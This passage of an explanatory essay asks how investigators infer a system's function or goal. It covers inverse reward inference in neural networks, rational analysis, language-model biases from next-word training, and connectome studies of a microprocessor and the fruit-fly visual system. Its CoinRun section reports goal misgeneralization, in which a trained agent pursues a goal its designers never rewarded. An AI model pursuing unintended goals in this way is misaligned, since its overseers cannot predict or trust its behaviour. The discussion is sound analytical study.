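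One can also start from the reward and work forwards. If agreement earns *g* more than disagreement and the neurons agree with probability *q*, they should choose *q* to maximise

*qg* − 2*λ*[ln 2 + *q* ln *q* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*)],

where the bracket is the information that each neuron's response carries about the other. The maximum is at *g* = 2*λ* ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), and for *q* = 0.9 this is again 4.39*λ*. The published constant would give twice as much.

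The inference in this example depends heavily on assuming that the network is optimal. Two neurons might agree 90 per cent of the time because of an accident of wiring, and as long as each responds to the other in the same way, the formula would still give a reward for agreement. Deriving a reward from the formula is therefore no evidence that anything optimised the network. The assumptions do exclude some networks, though. If one neuron tends to copy another that ignores it, no reward function fits the pair, because neurons in an optimal pair must influence each other equally.

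### The simulated networks

Chalk and colleagues tested the method on a simulated network of eight neurons with an external input that could take two values. The network earned a reward of 1 for firing exactly two spikes with one input and six with the other, and 0 otherwise. They optimised the neurons' responses for this reward and the coding cost, then tried to recover the reward from the network's activity alone. No simple formula gives the reward when there is an external input, so they searched numerically for the reward that made the observed activity most likely.

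Eight neurons and two inputs give 512 combinations, and the method could give each its own reward. The inferred rewards nevertheless fell into two groups, and the higher group contained only the states with the right number of spikes for the input. Chalk and colleagues observe that it would be hard to guess this rule from the network's activity or individual neurons' responses. They also used the inferred reward to predict how the neurons' responses should change if one input became rarer or a neuron died. The predictions improved with more data.

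In another simulation, seven neurons received an image of seven black or white pixels and had to convey whether at least four were active. Each neuron's response changed smoothly with the number of active pixels and showed no obvious threshold at four. But the inferred reward fell onto two curves, one for images with at least four active pixels and one for the rest, so the method recovered the feature the network was built to encode.

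These results show that the calculation can be reversed, but not that real networks satisfy its assumptions, because Chalk and colleagues optimised each network for the kind of objective that their method looks for. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, they assumed a particular planner, and it was the correct one. They acknowledge that the method could mislead if a network is only approximately optimal. They also assume that all neurons share one reward and that each is optimised with full knowledge of the others' behaviour.

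Relaxing the last two assumptions could make the problem much harder. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that when several agents respond to one another, an agent's exact reward can be impossible to recover from a fixed pair of policies. In some cases, one also can't find a substitute reward that reliably leads to nearly the same strategic behaviour.

### Unlisted costs and larger networks

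The method assumes that the coding cost is the only cost. Real neurons also use energy when they fire, and Chalk and colleagues note that the inferred reward will include any cost the investigator leaves out. Suppose two neurons receive a reward of *g* for agreeing, and each spike has an energy cost of *m*. They will behave as if there were no energy cost and the reward were *g* for agreement minus *m* for each spike. The method will infer this second reward, which makes silence appear to be part of the network's function.

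If energy becomes more plentiful, the neurons should adapt by firing more under the first description but not under the second. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) describes the same difficulty in studies of travel, where an inferred reward can include the effects of beliefs and constraints that the model omits. If commuters avoid a bridge because they wrongly believe it is closed, a model that leaves out their beliefs will represent them as disliking the bridge.

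A further problem is that a network of *n* neurons has 2ⁿ states, so estimating a separate reward for each one soon takes an unmanageable amount of data and computation. For larger networks, Chalk and colleagues replaced the exact value of each state with an approximation that had far fewer parameters. They tested this on a ring of 12 neurons that was rewarded when exactly four neighbouring neurons were active. The approximation had 78 parameters for 4,096 states, so many different reward functions were consistent with the same fitted network. The researchers had to assume something about the form of the reward to choose one.

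The researchers compared three assumptions: that only a few states have any reward, that the reward depends on pairs of neurons, and that it depends only on how many neurons are active. All three gave a reasonable fit to the true reward over the states that the network visited. But when the researchers raised the coding cost and optimised the network again, only the first two predicted how its activity would change. So a reward function can look right under the conditions it was inferred from and still be wrong about others. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also narrows the candidates by assuming that rewards are sparse or have a simple mathematical structure. Such assumptions come from the investigator, and a complete description of the network would not supply them.

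Chalk and colleagues suggest checking such assumptions by changing the conditions and seeing whether the inferred reward predicts the network's new responses. This works only if the network adapts. A brain might reorganise itself, at least in part, after losing a cell. An artificial network with fixed weights keeps applying the same rules to whatever activity remains, so an engineer has to retrain it to run the test, and must choose the objective for that training.

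## Predicting behaviour from an assumed task

An investigator can also work in the opposite direction and start with an objective. She assumes that a system performs a certain task, works out how an ideal system would perform it in the same environment, and checks whether the real system behaves that way. If her predictions come true, she may think she has found the system's objective without examining its mechanism. Whether she is right depends on how she chose the task and how many other tasks would have led to the same predictions.

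### Rational analysis

In 1990 the psychologist John Anderson turned this procedure into a method for studying the mind, which he called *rational analysis*. Its steps are roughly these:

1. State the system's goal.
2. Describe the environment in which the system pursues it.
3. Assume as little as possible about the system's limits.
4. Derive the best behaviour, given the first three steps.
5. Compare this with what people actually do.
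6. If the two don't match, revise the analysis and try again.

Anderson applied the method to memory. He assumed that the goal is to find useful memories without wasting effort on useless ones. Let *p* be the probability that a memory will be useful, *G* the value of finding a useful one and *C* the effort of checking one. The best policy is to check memories from the highest *p* to the lowest and stop when *pG* falls below *C*. If *G* is 100 and *C* is 2, the search should stop once *p* falls below 2 per cent. People should therefore recall something more easily the more likely they are to need it.

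To test this, Anderson needed an estimate of *p*, so he and Lael Schooler looked for one outside the laboratory. In 1991 they examined the words in New York Times headlines, the words adults spoke to young children, and the senders of Anderson's email. The longer it had been since an item last appeared, the less likely it was to appear on a given day. The odds fell roughly as a power of the elapsed time, so each doubling of the interval cut them by about the same proportion. People's recall declines along a similar curve in memory experiments.

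The result is impressive because the headlines and the memory experiments are largely separate sources of data, although people write headlines and emails, and their memories may affect what they write. The match doesn't show that the brain estimates what it will need, because a brain whose memory traces faded at the right rate would produce the same curve without representing any goal.

### How anyone knows that a calculator adds

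The psychologist Nick Chater and colleagues defended starting with function by imagining a pocket calculator with unfamiliar symbols. Someone who knows that it adds will find it much easier to work out what the symbols mean and what the circuits do. For example, if the symbols are decimal digits, the one that leaves every other digit unchanged when added to it must be 0. When two digits have a two-digit sum, its first symbol is always 1. Adding 1 to itself then gives 2, adding 1 again gives 3, and so on.

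Bechtel and Shagrir ask how she would know that it adds. One answer is that she could guess and check. If the calculator multiplied, one digit, 0, would give itself as the result whatever digit it was paired with. No digit does that in addition, so a wrong guess would soon fail. This defence is fair for calculators, because they have few plausible functions and she can try every pair of digits, but a brain area has far more possible functions and nobody can supply all its inputs.

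Even a successful guess tells her only the computed function, not the calculator's served task.

### Choosing a goal to fit the data

A goal is harder to check when the investigator can change it after seeing the results. In a famous reasoning puzzle, four cards show A, K, 2 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The logical answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most choose A alone or A and 2.

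In 1994 Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater proposed that people try to choose the cards likely to tell them most about whether the rule holds, in a world where most of the properties that rules mention are rare. Given that goal and environment, 2 is a better choice than 7, so the same answers that had looked like mistakes are close to ideal.

In 2011, Matt Jones and Bradley Love objected to this kind of flexibility in the large body of work that explains thought as ideal *Bayesian* inference, in which a reasoner combines prior expectations with new evidence according to the laws of probability. They argued that researchers often chose the goal, the possible hypotheses and the prior expectations without measuring the environment or studying the mechanism. With so many free choices, a model could fit the data more because of the researcher's ingenuity than because the mind is rational.

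Chater and several colleagues replied that Jones and Love had attacked a position hardly anyone held, since many Bayesian researchers do study mechanisms and environments. Thomas Griffiths and others, answering a similar criticism a year later, distinguished the Bayesian framework, which can accommodate almost any behaviour, from the particular models built within it, whose predictions can fail. Oaksford and Chater's account is testable in this way because it implies that people should choose 7 more often when the properties in the rule are common.

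This reply is convincing for models that researchers test on new data, but it doesn't show that a model's goal is the only one that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that any goal can fit people's behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. Rational analysis avoids this result by assuming a nearly ideal planner, so its conclusions about goals depend on that assumption.

### Adding the cost of thinking

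People's behaviour is often far from ideal, and *resource-rational analysis* tries to explain why. Falk Lieder and Griffiths described it in 2020 as a way to find the best use of limited time and computing power. The investigator still begins with a problem and its ideal solution. She then lists the algorithms the mind might be able to run, finds the one that best balances accuracy against the time and computing power it uses, and compares its behaviour with people's. Ku and colleagues recommend using language models' departures from the ideal in the same way, to look for possible algorithms in the models.

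The approach can explain why an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. Suppose someone guesses a date by starting from a number she has just seen, which is 40 years too late, and each step of thought halves the remaining error. The first four steps remove 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 years of error. If a step is worth the effort only when it removes more than four years of error, the best policy available to her is to stop after the third step, which leaves her guess five years too late and therefore biased towards the number she saw.

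This is more realistic than assuming unlimited computation, but it gives the investigator another quantity to adjust. If the guess had been ten years too late, she could have assumed that each step takes a little longer. She can limit such adjustments by measuring how long a step takes, or by paying people more for accuracy and checking whether the bias shrinks. She also needs to know which algorithms the system's mechanism can run, so the method depends more on Marr's lower two levels as it accounts for limits more accurately.

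### The training objective as the task

Artificial networks seem to remove the hardest part of rational analysis, because engineers write down the training objective. Ku and colleagues place this objective at the computational level and use it to predict how a language model will behave.

Other researchers have been less consistent about what belongs at the computational level. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, apply the levels to several systems. For DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, they say the goal is to choose actions that maximise reward, which is a training objective. For a tool that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate, the goal is to improve patients' outcomes, which is a served task. For an image-processing network, the goal is to turn spatial data into a compact description that stays the same when objects move,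 which is closer to a computed function. Hamrick and Mohamed welcome disagreement with their classifications. A prediction from "the goal" at this level could therefore be a prediction from a training objective, a served task or a computed function.

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known analysis of this kind. It adapts Anderson's goal, environment and limits to a language model's training task, training data and architecture. The task was *autoregression*, or predicting the next word of a text, and the data came from the internet. McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a model trained on this task would favour probable text even when probability should be irrelevant.

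Their argument uses Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given an input satisfies

*P*(output | input) ∝ *P*(input | output) × *P*(output).

In a cipher that moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, only one output is correct, so the first term on the right should determine the answer. But for a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly, several outputs remain plausible. Suppose the coded message fits the right sentence ten times better than a wrong one, but the wrong sentence is a thousand times more common. The wrong sentence is then a hundred times more probable. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's behaviour should resemble the result of this calculation, not that the model carries it out.

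They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023, on eleven tasks. They took ordinary sentences from a news site, replaced some words to make less probable versions, and shuffled the words of those versions to make improbable ones. Between the most and least probable sentences, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51 to 13 per cent at decoding and from 97 to 53 per cent at reversing a list of words. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 counted letters correctly 97 per cent of the time when there were 30 but only 17 per cent when there were 29, probably because people write the number 30 more often.

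These results confirm the predictions, but some of the results would fit other objectives too. A person reading a smudged message would also do better with ordinary sentences than with scrambled ones, without having trained to predict the next word. Comparisons between similar tasks are more revealing. Both models were much better at a cipher that shifts letters by 13 places than at one that shifts them by two. The ciphers are equally complex, and someone who understood the rule would have little reason to find a shift of two harder. But the 13-place shift is about 60 times more common on the internet, where people use it to hide puzzle hints and spoilers.

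### What reasoning models changed

Later models do much better than GPT-4 on these tasks. Just asking GPT-4 to work step by step raised its average accuracy on ciphers to 32 per cent, from zero at most shifts, according to *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024). OpenAI then trained its o1 model to write out its reasoning before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on an early version of o1.

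The model o1 decoded 92 per cent of the most probable sentences and 47 per cent of the least probable, so it was still biased towards probable sentences. At first it did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones, perhaps because the tasks had become too easy. But when it had to sort words that all began with the letter *i*, it again did better in alphabetical than in reverse alphabetical order. It formed acronyms from the first or second letters of words almost perfectly, but it wrote far more reasoning when using the second letters, which people rarely do.

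Other tests from that period found similar effects. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) gave GPT-4o messages with each letter shifted by three places, the most familiar version of this cipher. It decoded all the English messages but only 28 per cent of those made from nonsense words. In *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) saw models decode part of a text and then guess the rest, sometimes writing a synonym of the correct word. When they added noise to 40 highly predictable texts, the accuracy of o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, fell from about 24 to 6 per cent.

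The most extensive recent evidence comes from counting. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models strings of identical items and asked how many there were. The models usually counted exactly up to some limit and then failed abruptly. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5's limit was 317. In 77 models tested with reasoning switched on and off, the median change in the limit was zero, even though reasoning typically used 224 times as much text.

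Beyond the limit, badly wrong answers were often round numbers, much as GPT-4 did better with 30 letters than with 29. But a preference for common numbers doesn't explain every error. Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of its 47 errors past the limit, and there is no obvious reason why 337 should be more common than 437. These errors look more like a fault in how the model keeps count.

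Models trained on the same task can also make different mistakes. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models to count the words in identical short lists. In one comparison, a Qwen model was always right about lists of ten items but right only 5 per cent of the time about lists of eleven, because it tended to give a nearby even number. When a large Llama model was wrong, its answer was almost always too low. In all seven models, a simple calculation on the internal activity could usually recover the correct count even when the answer was wrong. All these models had learned to predict text, so the objective alone can't explain why they failed differently. McCoy and colleagues' approach also considers the training data and architecture, which do differ, but the more of the behaviour these explain, the less is left for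 the objective to explain.

### Training after next-word prediction

In 2023, McCoy and colleagues set aside *post-training*, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. They guessed that next-word prediction would matter more because it takes up much more of training. They said a full analysis would have to include both.

Later evidence suggests that post-training can strengthen existing habits and create new ones. In the Qwen models that Ait Hou and colleagues examined, the preference for even numbers existed before instruction training and grew stronger afterwards. By contrast, *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models choose numbers from a range, found that only the instruction-trained versions avoided round numbers. Before that training, the models chose numbers such as 5 and 15 somewhat more often than chance. An analyst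 who considered only next-word prediction would therefore have expected the wrong bias in the instruction-trained versions.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that next-word training favours a probable continuation even if it is false or incoherent, whereas fine-tuning can penalise an answer for being inappropriate. On the selected-effect view of function, a language model's task depends on which behaviour its training reinforced, so models with different training perform different tasks, and a chatbot may have had several functions in succession.

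When a model has been trained on several objectives, a failed prediction based on one can be explained by another. McCoy and colleagues attribute o1's improvement to its training in reasoning and its remaining bias to next-word prediction. That is plausible, but almost any mixture of success and failure would fit it. Their account does still predict the direction of the bias, so it would be evidence against the account if a model regularly did better with improbable sentences than with probable ones.

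### Whether surprisal is a computational-level theory

Psychologists who study reading have used language models to test Surprisal Theory, which holds that people find words with higher surprisal harder to process. The *surprisal* of a word is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the word given the words before it. With logarithms to base 2, a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. People do tend to read words with higher surprisal more slowly. Supporters of the theory often describe it as a computational-level theory, because the formula doesn't include how a reader represents the sentence.

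In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) argue that probabilities taken from a language model don't amount to such a theory. They compared the predictions of three small models, GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa, with the words people had supplied to complete about 3,000 sentences. The final probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia agreed closely (a correlation of 0.92), but Pythia's probabilities for likely words rose gradually from layer to layer, while GPT-2's changed sharply at the end. In Pythia's early layers, the leading candidates were mostly fragments of computer code and punctuation.

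These differences alone are a weak objection. Marr expected different algorithms to carry out the same computation, and Buxó-Lugo and colleagues accept that this is normal for a theory at his top level. Their better argument is that such a theory should explain what readers compute and why that computation suits the readers' purpose. A probability from a model that nobody understands explains neither. This argument applies less to the original versions of Surprisal Theory, because they specified the sentence structures whose probabilities a reader must track.

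An error in a set of reading times cited by more than 120 papers shows that a good fit may prove little. In 2025, the dataset's maintainers announced that the times were misaligned with the text by one word. Researchers had reported that surprisal predicted the effort of reading a word, but they had used the time for a neighbouring word. The maintainers advised them to repeat their analyses. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues think they should also ask why the original analyses had worked so well.

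### The coin at the end of the level

Predicting a model's behaviour from its training objective is different from saying the model pursues that objective. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) points out that a simple objective can produce more complicated ones. Evolution favours survival and reproduction, but animals also guard territory and form social bonds. A trained system might likewise come to pursue something its designers never rewarded.

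*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When it was then put in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. Because the agent had kept its skill, the paper distinguishes this result from cases in which an agent died or got stuck.

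On the training levels, going to the coin and going to the end earned the same reward. Both were ideal solutions to the training task, so the fourth step of rational analysis, deriving the best behaviour, had more than one answer. Someone who assumed that the agent wanted coins could have predicted its success on every training level and still been wrong about what it would do when the coin moved. This is a real example of the problem Hubinger and colleagues had illustrated with a hypothetical about red doors.

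A little variety in training can distinguish between tasks that would otherwise fit the agent's behaviour equally well. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the researchers scattered the coins across the last fifth of each level during training, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere. The training objective was still to reward reaching the coin, so the change in behaviour came from the environment.

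How often an agent collects a coin can also be misleading evidence that it was pursuing the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the displaced coin in 59 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.5 per cent. The researchers thought that the small difference might only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The experiments show that the agent wasn't reliably pursuing coins, but not that it represented the end of the level as a target. A habit of running right and jumping over obstacles would produce much the same behaviour. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to search for a goal in the network's weights and activity.

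### What a correct prediction supports

A correct prediction supports a claim about the computed function most directly, because it concerns what the system does with particular inputs. That function includes the system's mistakes. GPT-4 sometimes answered 30 when it received 29 letters, so counting was at best an idealised description of what it computed. McCoy and colleagues predicted this error from the way the model had learned, but an analyst who assumed perfect counting would have missed it. Each test confirms the function only for the inputs tested, and behaviour can change greatly on inputs just outside them, as it did in CoinRun.

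Engineers usually know the training objective already, but a correct prediction can show that the objective affected the system. The prediction alone can't identify the objective, because other objectives could have led to the same behaviour.

The best evidence that a system serves a particular task comes from comparing similar systems that do different jobs. McCoy and colleagues describe Clark's nutcrackers, birds that bury thousands of seeds and dig them up months later. Nutcrackers do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, related birds that depend much less on buried seeds. Researchers predicted this difference from how the birds live, without needing to examine a brain. The comparison supports the view that a nutcracker's memory is partly for finding seeds, although two species can differ in many other ways.

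Predictions from an assumed task are least informative about represented goals. A nutcracker may store the position of each seed, or it may dig when it recognises a landmark. It would find its food either way, so an investigator could move the landmarks to find out which method the bird uses.

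## Finding function in complete wiring diagrams of chips and brains

Another way to find out how a nutcracker locates its seeds would be to look inside its brain. Nobody has a wiring diagram of a nutcracker's brain, but researchers have complete diagrams of an early microprocessor and of the brain of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, and have used them to try to work out what the parts do. Most of their findings concern the computed function, but one group of fly neurons also seems to represent a goal.

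### Neuroscience methods on a known chip

The MOS 6502 microprocessor ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and an almost identical chip ran an early Atari games console. The Visual6502 project stripped the casing from several chips with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the connections of 3,510 transistors, the switches that make up the chip's logic gates. The map was accurate enough for a simulator to run old video games while recording the state of every transistor.

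In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) treated a simulated chip like a brain. Engineers already know how the chip works, so anyone can check whether the usual methods of neuroscience explain it correctly. Jonas and Kording took the correct explanation to be roughly what computer science students learn. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then changes a stored value or sends out a signal. An instruction to add two numbers, for example, switches on an arithmetic unit, which contains simple adders made of logic gates.

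The chip's "behaviours" were the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play them, so the experiments covered only the start of each game.

One experiment imitated studies of brain damage. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether the chip could still draw a game's first frame.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
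|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

A neuroscientist might conclude that each of the 186 transistors in the second row was specialised for one game, and that some were therefore "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call this kind of finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations that any game could use. For example, some of them might serve an instruction that shifts a number one place to the left, which only Donkey Kong uses before its first frame. Disabling them would then stop only Donkey Kong, even though shifting a number isn't specific to that game.

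Jonas and Kording also measured *tuning*, which in neuroscience means how a cell's firing rate varies with some feature of a stimulus. They counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a spike, and compared its spike rate with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five whose tuning curves they published is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. The tuning probably arose because both the screen and the chip's activity differed between stages of the game.

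Averaging the activity within regions of the chip produced rhythms much like those in brain recordings. These rhythms were by-products of the chip's computation, though in a brain they might suggest how regions communicate.

Another method, *Granger causality*, tests whether one region's past activity improves predictions of another region's future activity. It correctly found that the chip's registers, which store numbers, affect its accumulator, which holds results. But it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers when the chip ran Pitfall.

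The last analysis summarised the activity of all the transistors together as six patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. These signals are important, but someone who had found them would still not know that the chip follows instructions or how it adds.

### Whether the function was missing or only hard to find

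The chip data contained the answer that these methods failed to find, since the map of connections and the rule for how a transistor responds were enough for the simulator to reproduce the chip's operation. Once someone has chosen an encoding, the same description determines what the chip would do with any program. The chip therefore shows that a mechanism can determine which function is computed without making that function easy to discover.

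Jonas and Kording blame current methods rather than the data. They suggest that better theories would have helped, since someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for them. The search would be easier than the ambiguity of logic gates might suggest, because swapping every 0 and 1 turns an AND gate into an OR gate but leaves a standard one-bit adder an adder. Such an adder takes two digits and a carry, and gives a sum and a new carry. The carry wires would also show the order of the digits. The investigator would still need to get the idea of binary addition from somewhere other than the wiring.

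One objection to the experiment is that brains differ from processors. Neurons are slower and noisier than transistors, work in parallel, and typically have far more inputs. Jonas and Kording accept these differences but point out that several of them should make the chip easier to understand. It has only one physical type of transistor, it behaves the same way every time, and an experimenter can change any part of it. The choice of games is a better reason for caution, because if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, the lesions might have revealed which parts were needed for it. But neuroscientists also rarely find a behaviour that uses only one operation.

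Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) use the microprocessor to make a more optimistic point in *Connectomes*, a later review of wiring diagrams. They argue that nobody could make meaningful progress in reverse-engineering such a chip without a detailed wiring diagram, and that neuroscientists have had to study brains without one for most of their field's history. This is compatible with Jonas and Kording's position, since they say that their study depended on the map of the chip and object only to the idea that more data will bring understanding by itself.

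### The game in the cartridge

The lesion experiment also had a problem that better methods wouldn't have solved. Donkey Kong is a program stored in memory outside the processor, and the same processor can run Space Invaders with a different cartridge. An investigator with a complete description of the transistors could work out how the chip responds to every instruction, but not which instructions it will receive.

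Whether the mechanism determines the game therefore depends on what counts as part of the mechanism. A description of the processor alone determines only that it carries out a particular set of instructions. If the description also includes the cartridge and the contents of its memory, it determines how the console will respond to every movement of the joystick. Neither description includes the fact that the console is for entertainment.

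A trained network is more like a game console with its cartridge inserted, because its weights contain what it has learned. Much of what an animal has learned is probably in the strengths of its synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal one another. An investigator could therefore learn as much from a brain map as from the console and cartridge only if the map included those strengths.

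### What a connectome leaves out

Biologists published the first connectome, a map of the nervous system of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, about 40 years ago. The worm has only 302 neurons, but tracing them by hand through printed electron microscope images took about a decade. Better microscopes and artificial intelligence have since made it possible to map the fruit fly, which has roughly 400 times as many neurons.

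The word "complete" can be misleading here. The map of the 6502 was nearly a complete mechanism because every transistor follows the same known rule. Neurons follow many different rules, and a connectome doesn't record them. Kyllmann and Keesey list what else it omits:

- It counts the synapses between two neurons but doesn't measure how strongly one affects the other.
- It doesn't directly record whether a connection excites or inhibits. Software can guess from the appearance of a synapse which chemical it releases, but the same chemical can have opposite effects on different receptors.
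- It usually leaves out electrical connections between neurons, as well as chemicals that change how whole circuits behave.
- It records one moment in one animal's life, so it doesn't show how the connections change with experience.

These gaps are easiest to see in a circuit that detects motion. Suppose a cell receives signals from two neighbouring points in the eye, A and B, and fires only when both arrive together. An edge takes 50 milliseconds to travel between the points. The signal from A takes 60 milliseconds to reach the cell, and the signal from B takes 10.

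If the edge moves from A to B, both signals arrive 60 milliseconds after it passes A, and the cell fires. If the edge moves from B to A, the signals arrive 10 and 110 milliseconds after it passes B, and the cell stays silent. Swapping the two delays would make the cell prefer the opposite direction. The wiring diagram would be the same in both cases, so it can't determine which direction the cell detects. A complete mechanism would include the delays and therefore determine the direction.

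### Training a model of the fly's visual system

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, tried to fill such gaps by assuming a task. They modeled 64 cell types in the part of the fly's brain that processes motion. The model had 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections, arranged in 721 repeating columns that correspond to the facets of the eye. Each model neuron stood for a real one and had connections only where the connectome did.

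The researchers took the number of synapses from the connectome and the sign of each connection from data on neurotransmitters and their receptors. They didn't know how quickly each type of cell responds, its resting voltage, or the strength of a single synapse between any two cell types. By assuming that cells of the same type share these properties, they reduced the unknowns to 734 numbers. Without the connectome, they would have had to estimate more than a million.

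They then trained the model to work out how things were moving in video clips. A second, smaller network translated the model neurons' activity into an estimate of the motion at each point in the image. This network received only the activity at a single instant, so the model of the fly's brain had to detect motion by comparing one moment with the next.

The researchers trained 50 versions of the model without using any recordings from real neurons. They compared the ten that did best on the task with the results of 26 earlier experimental studies. Some visual neurons respond more to brightening (ON cells) and others to darkening (OFF cells). The typical prediction across the ten versions was right for all 32 cell types whose preference biologists already knew. The models also correctly identified T4 and T5, the fly's best-known motion detectors, and predicted that the cells feeding them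 would not be selective for motion.

Lappalainen and colleagues tested which assumptions mattered by building models that lacked some of them. A related project by Nishiura (2025) kept the connectome but trained the model to predict what would happen next rather than estimate motion.

| Model | ON or OFF preference | Preferred direction of motion |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed wiring, trained to estimate motion | Accurate | Accurate for T4 and T5 |
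| Detailed wiring, random values for the unknowns | Accurate | Poor |
| Only the wiring between cell types, trained to estimate motion | Poor | Poor |
| Detailed wiring, trained to predict the future (Nishiura) | T4 and T5 separated correctly | Only partly right |

The second row fits the example of the two delays. Whether a cell prefers light or dark probably depends mostly on which connections excite and which inhibit. The researchers had supplied this, but not the timing that a cell's preferred direction depends on. The third row shows that the task wasn't enough either. The model also needed the connections between individual neurons, because a motion detector has to compare particular neighbouring points.

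### A task in place of a measurement

The 734 unknown numbers describe physical properties of the fly, such as how fast a cell's voltage changes. Training on a task was a way to estimate these missing parts of the mechanism. If biologists could measure them all, they could put the measurements into the model and see whether it detected motion, without assuming that it should. So these results don't show that the fly's wiring has no definite function until someone supplies a task.

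The assumed task also didn't come from the connectome. Researchers had studied motion detection in flies for decades, and Lappalainen and colleagues chose the circuit partly because they could check their predictions against that work. They inferred the mechanism from the wiring and the task, whereas the question here is whether an investigator could infer the task from the mechanism. Their training objective also belongs only to the model, since a fly's brain was never scored on estimating motion in video clips.

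Their method might still help an investigator choose between tasks. She could train the same wiring on each task and see which model best predicted the real neurons. Nishiura's result suggests that estimating motion might do better than predicting the future, but the comparison is hard to interpret because a system that predicts moving images also needs to detect motion. A poor match could also mean that training found a bad solution to the right task.

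Recordings can fill the gaps more directly. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this with pairs of simulated networks. In each pair, a teacher network stood for a real brain. A student network with the same connections but different initial neuron and synapse properties learned to reproduce the teacher's activity.

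The shared connections were often not enough to determine the activity, even when the network performed a specific task. But when the student learned to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the activity of its other neurons came to match the teacher's too. This can work because neurons in a network influence one another, so a wrong value for one neuron tends to affect the activity of others. The theory also indicates which neurons would be most useful to record.

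Recordings measure the system's own states, so they narrow the possibilities without an assumption about what the system is for. This supports the view that the assumed task in the fly model made up for missing measurements. But the result depends on the student having the right kind of equations. If real neurons also influence one another through chemicals that the model leaves out, a good match to a few cells might not extend to the rest.

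### Predicting what unrecorded cells do

Researchers can sometimes predict what a neuron responds to without training a model. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) points out that most successful explanations of the fly's circuits came after physiologists had discovered what the circuits did. Seung wanted to predict function before anyone had measured it. Biologists had recorded from fewer than a fifth of the cell types in the fly's optic lobe, so many candidates remained.

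The main prediction concerned three types of cell called Dm3, whose responses nobody had reported. Seung reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The strongest input to Dm3 cells comes from Tm1 cells.
2. There is one Tm1 cell for each facet of the eye, and earlier recordings showed that it responds mainly to light from about that one facet.
3. So the Tm1 cells that connect to a Dm3 cell show which part of the visual field affects it.
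4. For a typical Dm3 cell, the strongest of these inputs come from three facets in a row.
5. Therefore a Dm3 cell should respond best to a line or edge that lies along the row.

Across more than 1,200 Dm3 cells, the patterns of input were typically about four times as long as they were wide. The patterns for the three Dm3 types pointed in different directions, matching the axes of the eye's hexagonal grid. Seung made similar predictions for three types of TmY cell, which receive signals from Dm3 cells and pass information towards the centre of the brain.

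Seung based this prediction on more than the wiring. He relied on earlier recordings from Tm1 cells, assumed that a Dm3 cell adds up its inputs, and used the cells' connections to the eye to interpret the internal signals in terms of light. Still, he didn't have to assume that the circuit detects edges.

Currier and Clandinin (2025) have since tested predictions of this kind in *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function (1/3)*. They recorded the visual responses of 43 types of fly cell and compared them with predictions from the connectome. The predictions were accurate for orientation but surprisingly poor for the size of the area a cell responds to. Kyllmann and Keesey report that these recordings confirmed Seung's prediction about Dm3.

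A cell's preferred orientation might be easier to predict than the size of the area it responds to. For example, a cell might receive ten synapses from each of three facets in a row, and one synapse from each of many facets on either side. It should prefer edges along the row however much the single synapses matter, but if they matter a lot, it will respond to a much wider area. Currier and Clandinin found that strong inputs have a disproportionately large influence, so adding up synapses could exaggerate the effect of the weak ones.

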